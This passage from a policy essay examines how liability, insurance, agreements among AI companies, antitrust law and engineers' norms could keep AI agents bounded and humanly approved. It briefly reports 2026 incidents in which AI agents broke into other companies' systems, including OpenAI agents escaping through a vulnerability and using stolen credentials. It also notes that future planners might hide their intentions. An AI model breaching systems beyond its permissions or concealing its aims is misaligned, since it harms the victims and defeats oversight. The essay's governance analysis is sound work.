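Charging companies for catastrophic risk through near-miss cases only works if near misses are common. If a company can pay at most $20 billion in one case, ten near misses per catastrophe would be enough to charge for a loss of about $200 billion, but a loss of $20 trillion would take 1,000. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve systems before release instead.

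The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into other companies' systems, suggest that near misses happen with current models. They may become rarer with the long-term planners that worry Cohen and colleagues, because those systems could hide their intentions. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged this problem and suggested giving heavy weight to how closely the particular harm is connected with the larger risk.

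Existing law is also an obstacle. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages, which in the clinical trial example is 200. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change these rules. A jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and if the true figure were 0.02%, the award would be ten times too high. He replies that regulators have to make the same estimate when they decide how strict to be, and do so before seeing how the system fails.

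### Whether insurers can price the risk

Suppose the developer covers the first $20 billion of losses itself and insures the next $30 billion. If the annual risk of a loss that uses up all the coverage is 1%, the premium should be about $300 million before the insurer's expenses and profit. The premium gives the developer a reason to choose a bounded design only if the insurer charges less for one.

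Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will charge less for safer designs. They point to cyberattack insurance, where companies often kept incidents secret and insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums afterwards. If AI insurers also charged by revenue, the developer would pay the $300 million whichever design it chose, and a bounded design would save it only the $200 million risk to its own funds.

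*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Trout discloses that he works at a start-up that insures AI. He notes that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on certain controls, and that AI insurers can attack a system in tests to see how it fails. Even a crude premium would discourage companies from using AI too heavily, since it would rise with the scale of use. That would slow the industry, but it wouldn't favour a bounded agent over an unrestricted one. To do that, an insurer would have to take the design into account, for instance by requiring that a person approve payments to new suppliers. Insurers can assess the design more easily than they can estimate how likely the agent is to cause a catastrophe.

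Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000. A similar fifty-fold underestimate would cut the $300 million premium to $6 million. But reactors changed slowly and could not change their behavior to pass an inspection, so this success may not carry over to AI agents.

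The limited amount of insurance available is a more immediate problem. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. A developer would need 600 such policies to reach $30 billion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the multibillion-dollar cover the largest companies want does not exist.

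Imposing the $50 billion requirement today would therefore exclude every developer that couldn't provide most of the money itself. Large companies could insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, but Trout says these are not independent enough to act as a check. He suggests that AI companies form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If that fails, he says, governments could force insurers to pool the risk. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay. In the example, four rivals with $20 billion each could cover the missing $80 billion, and this liability would give them a strong reason to object to the first company's agent.

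### Proof, delay and survivors

A victim has to show what caused the harm, but Schwarcz and Wolff observe that a company hit by malicious software may never learn that an attacker used AI to write it. Where the role of AI is clear, courts may not need to understand the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Strict liability makes proof even easier because the victim doesn't have to identify a careless decision. But it doesn't help with long chains of causes. Weil gives the example of a developer whose open model helps rivals catch up, which leads another company to rush out a dangerous product. No court would make the first developer pay for the harm that product causes.

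Lawsuits are also slow. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year and would pay damages after five years, its $200 million expected cost is worth only about $124 million today. Weil replies that companies respond to the damages they expect, so legislators can influence them by setting clear rules before any case reaches court. Insurance helps more, because the developer pays the premium before anything goes wrong.

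Neither liability nor compulsory insurance works for the risk of human extinction. Nobody would be left to sue, and an insurer would have no reason to charge for the risk because it would never have to pay the claim. Punitive damages for near misses are the only part of these proposals that could make a developer pay for creating that risk.

### The law and the insurance market in 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, the National Law Review reports. Without this rule, developers could have had a stronger defence if their systems were more autonomous, which would have favoured the designs that liability should discourage. But the rule doesn't create strict liability, and a claimant who relies on negligence still has to prove it.

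The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. In Europe, a product liability directive due to apply from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

State legislatures have mostly kept liability narrow. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with one that dropped general duties of care for developers and users of AI. Texas's AI law protects defendants when someone else uses their system for a purpose the law prohibits. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. For a developer with a 1% annual risk of such an incident, the expected penalty is at most $10,000 a year.

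An Illinois bill from February would have gone in the opposite direction from Aguirre. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that it would protect developers from civil lawsuits over events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to meet requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports, which it could also do by accepting the EU's safety rules, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). For a developer that qualified, the expected cost in the $100 billion example would fall from $200 million to zero.

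Supporters of stricter rules have drafted bills too. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would apply to any frontier model that causes such harm, so a bounded design would benefit only by being less likely to cause it. A companion bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

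On 30 September, US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). By mid-October the Trump administration also supported liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflict over who would pay. Senate negotiators had separately discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, combined with limits on state AI laws, but Reuters (2026) described that measure as unlikely to pass in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

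No government appears to have made catastrophe insurance compulsory for AI developers yet, and insurers have begun to withdraw ordinary cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that companies may avoid AI they can't insure.

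Exclusions as broad as WR Berkley's would apply to AI tools and agents alike. But Verisk is also considering an exclusion for agentic AI. If insurers adopted it and continued to cover tools, a company that let an agent pay its suppliers would have to bear the risk itself or buy a specialist policy, while one that kept a clerk in charge of payments would not.

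## Agreements among AI companies

Companies could promise one another to keep an approval step, so that none of them loses customers by being the only careful one. They need not wait for insurers or legislators to do this. How long such a promise lasts depends on what each company expects to happen if it breaks it.

### Why companies underinvest in safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why ordinary business incentives might fail to make AI safe. In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators set minimum standards. But buyers of AI often can't tell how safe a system is, and developers and regulators also struggle to measure safety. Much of the harm also falls on people who neither make nor buy the system, such as a defendant whom a biased program rates as likely to reoffend.

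Competition further weakens the incentives for safety because rivals cut corners to keep up with one another, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Drug companies also compete, but Askell and colleagues think competition harms safety less in that industry because regulation, liability and market pressure make companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

The argument only works if being first is valuable, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. A later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies that lose little by arriving second have less reason to cut corners.

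To find out when companies would cooperate, the paper considers two developers that each choose whether to develop responsibly. Let *p* be the chance that the rival does. A company earns *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if only its rival is and *d* if neither is. It does better by being responsible when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A company therefore has more reason to be careful when it trusts the others more (a higher *p*), gains more if everyone is careful (a higher *a*), loses less from being careful alone (a higher *b*), gains less from cheating (a lower *c*) and fares worse if everyone cheats (a lower *d*). A fine for cheating helps by lowering both *c* and *d*.

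Askell and colleagues mention two American industries that have tried to regulate themselves. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies run a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because it isn't purely voluntary, since a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions.

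### An agreement that enforces itself

Suppose two vendors of invoice software agree to require a clerk's approval for every payment. Each earns $10 million a year while both comply. If one secretly drops this requirement, it earns $18 million that year. Its rival then finds out and drops the requirement too, which ends the agreement, and each earns $4 million a year from then on.

Let δ be the value a vendor puts on a dollar next year, compared with a dollar now. In millions, complying for good is worth 10/(1 − δ), and breaking the agreement is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Complying pays when

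δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 8/14,

or about 57%. A company that discounts future profits at 10% a year values next year at 91% of this year, so it would comply easily. No regulator has to fine anyone, because the lost future profit does the work of a fine.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If the breach takes two years to discover, the vendor earns $18 million in both years, and complying pays only if δ² is at least 8/14, or δ is at least about 76%. If an inspector found the breach within three months, and profits came in evenly through the year, a δ of 11% would be enough. An inspector with no power to punish can therefore still sustain an agreement, as long as the rival learns what the inspector finds.

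Vendors that place more value on future earnings also need less trust in each other at the start. Suppose a vendor that complies while its rival cheats earns only $1 million in the first year. If it values a dollar earned next year at 80 cents today, complying is the better choice when it thinks its rival is at least 16% likely to comply. If it values that dollar at 60 cents, the likelihood must be at least 75%.

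Permanent collapse is a harsh response to what might be an honest mistake, and Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness can stop a misunderstanding from destroying trust. But forgiveness also makes cheating more profitable. If the vendors restored their agreement after one year at $4 million, a cheat would gain $8 million and then lose only $6 million, so cheating would always pay. If they waited two years, complying would again pay only if δ were at least about 76%.

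### When a lead puts a company beyond punishment

The threat of retaliation deters a company from breaking an agreement only if its rival can still hurt it afterwards. That is a fair assumption for invoice software, but a laboratory that breaks an agreement on AI research might get so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

Suppose a breach has a chance *q* of producing such a lead, which would keep the company earning $18 million a year. Otherwise its profit falls to $4 million a year. Its expected annual profit after the first year is then 4 + 14*q* million dollars. When *q* exceeds 43%, this is more than the $10 million it would earn by complying, and even a company that cared about the future as much as the present would break the agreement. If the lead were worth $100 million a year, a chance of just over 6% would be enough.

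Very rapid progress causes a similar problem. Askell and colleagues note that it makes development more like a game that companies play once, with little time left for retaliation. A company that values next year's payoff at 91% of this year's, but sees a 40% chance that the race will be over by then, effectively values it at 55%, which is too low to sustain cooperation. But Askell and colleagues also cite work on long research races in which a front-runner with a big lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so it might be careful even though rivals could not force it to be.

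Companies' beliefs about the prize for winning the AI race matter as much as the prize itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race in which a larger advantage for the winner makes an agreement rational in fewer cases. The article notes that President Trump's remark "whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to assuming the largest possible advantage.

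### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulate 100 developers that race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whoever does better. Each developer works either safely or unsafely throughout a race. Unsafe work is cheaper and, in the main runs, one and a half times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

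Two unsafe developers share the prize sooner than two safe ones, if they avoid disaster. If working unsafely is *s* times as fast and carries a disaster risk of *r*, the unsafe pair does better than the safe pair when *s*(1 − *r*) is more than 1. When *s* is 1.5, this is true for any risk below 33%. Above 78%, safe work spreads without help. An agreement is useful between 33% and 78%, where both developers would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway because unsafe developers win races against safe ones.

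Before each race, a developer may offer to work safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both developers agree. If one then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow the violator down. A developer that does this also slows itself somewhat. Developers who never committed face no punishment.

In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers are those that commit, keep their promises and punish cheats. A rival gains little by refusing to commit, because these developers also work unsafely when competing with anyone who has made no promise. Below 33%, the risk-takers who decline to commit prevail. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised to work safely, could suppress much of this risk-taking, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation. Some cheats survive when punishment slows the punisher as much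 as the cheat.

What counts as over-regulation depends on whose losses are included. In this model, a disaster wipes out the developer's winnings but harms no one else, so a 30% risk can count as worthwhile innovation. If an agent's failure would also harm the public, safe work would be better for society even when the risk of disaster was much lower, and leaving developers free to refuse would be a serious gap.

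It is also unclear how one AI company could slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest publicly damaging the reputation of a company that cheats, and say that legal contracts could secure compliance. They leave commitments among more than two developers to later work. An overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that private and shared interests conflict much less when some developers have far more connections and influence than others, so there is less need for regulation.

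### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The theory predicts this outcome for a promise that binds only one company. Anthropic alone would have borne the disadvantages of being careful, and no rival had promised anything in return.

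A company risks less if it promises to slow down only when its competitors do. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In Han and colleagues' model, developers who keep their promises behave similarly. However, these promises won't produce a pause if every company waits for the others to go first.

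The pauses that did happen were not part of any agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training and work on its next model, Astra, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in August that the training pause, which covered work towards deployment, lasted two weeks. In September OpenAI announced another pause for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident of additional safeguards. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop to keep a promise to rivals.

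Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident forced it. On 30 November the company said it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Anthropic also bars each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work.

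Not all of its rivals followed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had not promised to stop, so these releases did not break an agreement.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a three-step plan for a shared slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training, and says that developers could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they coordinated.

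Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is a small example of reciprocity, since one company's burdensome step led its closest rival to match it. Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared losing the lead over China, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

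Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's share listing despite his worries. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors stationed inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

In the invoice example, fast detection helped even without a regulator because the rival could retaliate. Embedded evaluators could help AI companies in the same way if rivals learned of breaches and could respond in time. They would achieve little against a company on its way to a decisive lead, and Karpf's point about government penalties holds in that case.

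Rivals also have to trust the evaluators. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, receives money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. According to the article, Anthropic will also pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A competitor might reasonably want a say in choosing the evaluators.

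In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls for Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's self-imposed wait is 14 days. The difference suggests that a company will accept a much longer wait if its rivals must accept it too.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is closer to an actual agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of oversight:

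- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes faults
- an independent outside auditor
- a board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, might treat a broken public promise as deception. That would indirectly penalize companies for breaking the accord, but the agency has not yet tried this.

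On 3 December US officials and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will implement controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews by then. Because the earliest deadline was four weeks away, the meeting provided no evidence of compliance.

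The accord currently sets no limits on autonomy or speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers and sell an agent that pays suppliers without asking anyone. The accord could still make a later agreement easier to enforce, since auditors who already work inside the companies could check new promises quickly.

### Limits on pace and limits on design

Most of the 2026 proposals restrict how fast companies develop AI rather than what they build. If every laboratory delayed its next agent by 90 days, customers would get the same unrestricted agent three months later. The delay could help a project such as Scientist AI catch up, but vendors of bounded systems would still face the same competitor. An agreement on design would keep safer designs in use for as long as it lasted, but it would also cost the companies money every year.

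The waiting period comes closest to combining the two, because it keeps people involved in research that a model might otherwise do alone. If a laboratory finishes a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research about 8% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days keeps it out between a third and a half of the time. Research would slow by less than this, because the laboratory could keep using its previous model.

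Breaches of a design limit are often easier to detect than breaches of an agreement on the pace of self-improvement. A customer's bank records show whether software paid a supplier without approval, and rivals could test many limits on products by buying them. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, so an agreement on the pace of self-improvement depends on inspectors inside the laboratories.

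### Competition law

Competition law treats agreements among rivals to hold back a product with suspicion because they usually harm customers. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts apply one of two tests. Some agreements, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

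A pact to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, and it might break antitrust law even if the companies meant well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which the law firm Holland & Knight cites, engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that this protected public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Holland & Knight expects courts to look more favourably on companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. That would be lawful partly because it leaves out a shared commitment to slow down, which is the commitment that matters most for pacing.

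Agreements on design may also carry legal risk. Vendors of AI invoice software could present an agreement to require an approval step as a safety standard, but a customer who wanted payments made overnight could call it a pact to withhold a better product. The customer might suspect that the vendors also wanted to charge for the extra work.

The methods that make an agreement self-enforcing add to the legal risk. To detect a breach, companies would have to learn about one another's plans, and a joint refusal to deal with a company that broke the agreement could look like an illegal boycott. An independent evaluator who published only whether each company had kept its promise would reduce the need for rivals to exchange secrets. A court could refuse to enforce a contract of the kind Han and colleagues suggest, and could penalise the companies for signing it.

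Existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, covers some joint research. Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver. An earlier Lawfare article proposes new legal safe harbours. It adds that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with shared research and testing more than with a joint slowdown.

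Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel and burden new companies with rules that only large ones can afford. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for a protective "moat". The concern is reasonable, since companies are most likely to keep an agreement without outside enforcement when it raises their profits. An exemption could be limited to a named safety measure, exclude prices and customers, and expire unless the government renewed it.

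A law imposing the same limit on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

### The losses companies have accepted

No AI company appears to have said how much revenue or profit it would give up to keep an agreement. The companies' statements are mostly about time.

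| Commitment or proposal | Who bears the loss | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | OpenAI alone | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause for its most capable models, September | OpenAI alone | Until it is confident of its safeguards |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic alone | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's wait before new models assist research | Anthropic alone | 14 days per model |
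| Amodei's proposed legal wait | All frontier companies | 60 to 90 days per model, with possible extensions |
| White House accord | Six signatories, through the cost of controls and audits | No end date announced |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. But he thinks safety researchers need "an extra year or two", and about nine such delays would add up to one year.

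Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the delay to cost much.

Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

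Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He has offered to delay powerful agents somewhat, which is a smaller sacrifice than agreeing not to sell them.

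## Professional norms among AI researchers and engineers

Companies that won't agree to give up powerful agents still need researchers and engineers to build them. If enough refused, the companies would have to keep to bounded designs even where no law or agreement required it. Refusing becomes a professional norm once researchers and engineers expect it of one another.

### How a norm restrains without a court

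If a manager at an invoice software company tells an engineer to remove the clerk's approval step, the engineer may refuse because they believe unapproved payments will hurt customers. Refusing is easier if the engineer expects colleagues to refuse as well, because the company then can't simply give the job to someone else. People in the field may also think less of someone who does the work. Journals can reject a paper, funders can withhold a grant and employers can decline to hire.

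People who believe in a norm follow it even when nobody is watching, but those who follow it to protect their reputation do so only if others would find out about a violation. Journals and funders can enforce a norm only on people who need to publish or need grants. A university biologist usually needs both, while an engineer at a rich AI company may need neither. The engineer's salary comes from an employer, who is often the one asking for the work in question.

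Engineers must also feel responsible for what they build. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list four traits that make a system more agentic: it needs fewer instructions about how to reach a goal, affects the world without a person in between, pursues a measurable objective and plans far ahead. Removing human approval strengthens the second trait. Chan and colleagues insist that people remain responsible however agentic the system becomes, but add that economic incentives and company culture also shape what developers do.

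### Why one refusal may or may not spread

A company can't easily punish a crowd, so an engineer risks less by refusing after colleagues have refused. If refusing alone costs an engineer $100,000 in lost pay and prospects, and each colleague who has already refused lowers that cost by $1,000, then an engineer who would give up $70,000 to avoid building the agent will refuse once 30 colleagues have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

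Suppose each of 100 engineers will refuse once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The engineer with a threshold of 0 refuses first, which leads the engineer with a threshold of 1 to refuse, then the engineer with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have refused. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first engineer would still refuse but nobody else would join, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

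In general, according to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), a refusal reaches everyone in a group of 100 only if, for every *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered group fails at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold that low. Someone who saw that lone refusal might conclude that the other 99 approved of the work, when most of them would have refused in a slightly different group. If everyone in a group needed just one other person to refuse first, nobody would refuse.

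Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko added some randomness to a simulation, a person with a threshold of 2 had about a 45% chance of joining a single refuser. A little randomness made the result depend less on the precise mix of thresholds and could start a movement in a group with no natural leader. But people in the simulation could also drop out again. Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI engineers.

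Conditional pledges could be a more reliable way for engineers to coordinate a refusal. If 100 engineers each told an organiser how many others would have to refuse before they would join, the organiser could announce that a refusal by all 100 on the same day would meet everyone's condition.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

A norm also needs a line that people can recognise. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws one at systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. The paper divides AI systems into five levels of autonomy, and the table applies these levels to invoice software.

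| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises an invoice |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends an invoice to accounts or to the fraud team |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Chooses a database and looks up a supplier |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Works through a mailbox with functions the developer supplied |
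| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to move money between accounts |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and products, and considered how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. A more autonomous agent can help with more tasks, but the risks to safety, security and privacy also grow. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such limits that they didn't foresee.

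Mitchell and three colleagues worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the agents got out through a previously unknown vulnerability and then used stolen credentials. This is the kind of breach that Mitchell and colleagues feared, although they did not estimate how often it would happen.

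Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. They conclude that fully autonomous systems have no clear benefit over semi-autonomous ones, which keep some human control. Supporters of full autonomy hope that highly general AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

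Coding agents make this line hard to apply. They write and run code, which puts them at the top level in the table, but a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment arguably stays within constraints set in advance. Based on the GitHub figures for working without any agents, developers could lose about half their commits if the norm excluded all coding agents. Allowing sealed agents would make the loss much smaller, but colleagues would have to judge whether the test environments were sealed well enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the field adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways to override agents and develop methods to verify that agents stay within limits. They intend human control to be permanent, but don't explain what should happen to a developer who abandons it.

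### Valuable technologies that societies declined

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She observes that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. She uses these examples to dispute the belief that somebody always builds a profitable technology, a belief that makes refusing to work on one seem pointless to an engineer.

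Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Grace argues that people can coordinate without a treaty. For example, even people who admire Victorian clothes rarely wear them in the street, because it would look odd. A small group can sustain a norm if people fear criticism both for breaking it and for failing to criticise others who do.

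Her list is better evidence that restraint happens than that practitioners cause it. Regulators and public opposition caused much of the restraint in nuclear power. American regulators also barred human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide, so restraint can do great harm. Because the list includes only technologies that people declined, it can't show how often they went ahead despite similar worries.

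Grace also uses a simple game to question whether AI developers must race. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. If either builds, there is a probability *d* of a disaster in which both lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building alone is therefore worth 9 − 20*d* on average, so if one player holds back, the other should too when *d* is above 45%. If one player builds, the other does better by building too when *d* is below 90%. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other, so a norm that led each to expect the other to hold back would be enough to make both hold back.

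The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 5–10%. At that level, building the AI is the better choice in Grace's game, whether or not the rival builds it. But Grace made up the payoffs for illustration, and the loss from human extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If each player lost 200 units in a disaster, matching the rival's choice would be best once the chance of disaster reached about 4%, which is below the researchers' estimates. A norm might therefore work among people who think disaster unlikely, provided they expect it to be terrible and trust their rivals to hold back.

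### Three cases of restraint in biology

Biologists have tried to restrain their own field several times, with different results.

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could defect | Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory | A scientist with embryos and a willing clinic | A few advanced laboratories, after years of work |
| What scientists gave up | Some experiments for about seven months, then the freedom to work without special precautions | A possible way to prevent some inherited diseases | A possible way to manufacture some drugs |
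| When formal rules took over | 1976, for US laboratories with federal health funding | Before 2018 in many countries, but only in 2021 in China's criminal code | No statute backed the call when it appeared |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or from tumour viruses might escape. Biologists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced most of the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year, and relaxed them as the work proved safer than many had feared.

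Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, so the people asking for restraint were also giving something up. The pause was short. Scientists who ignored the later guidelines could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

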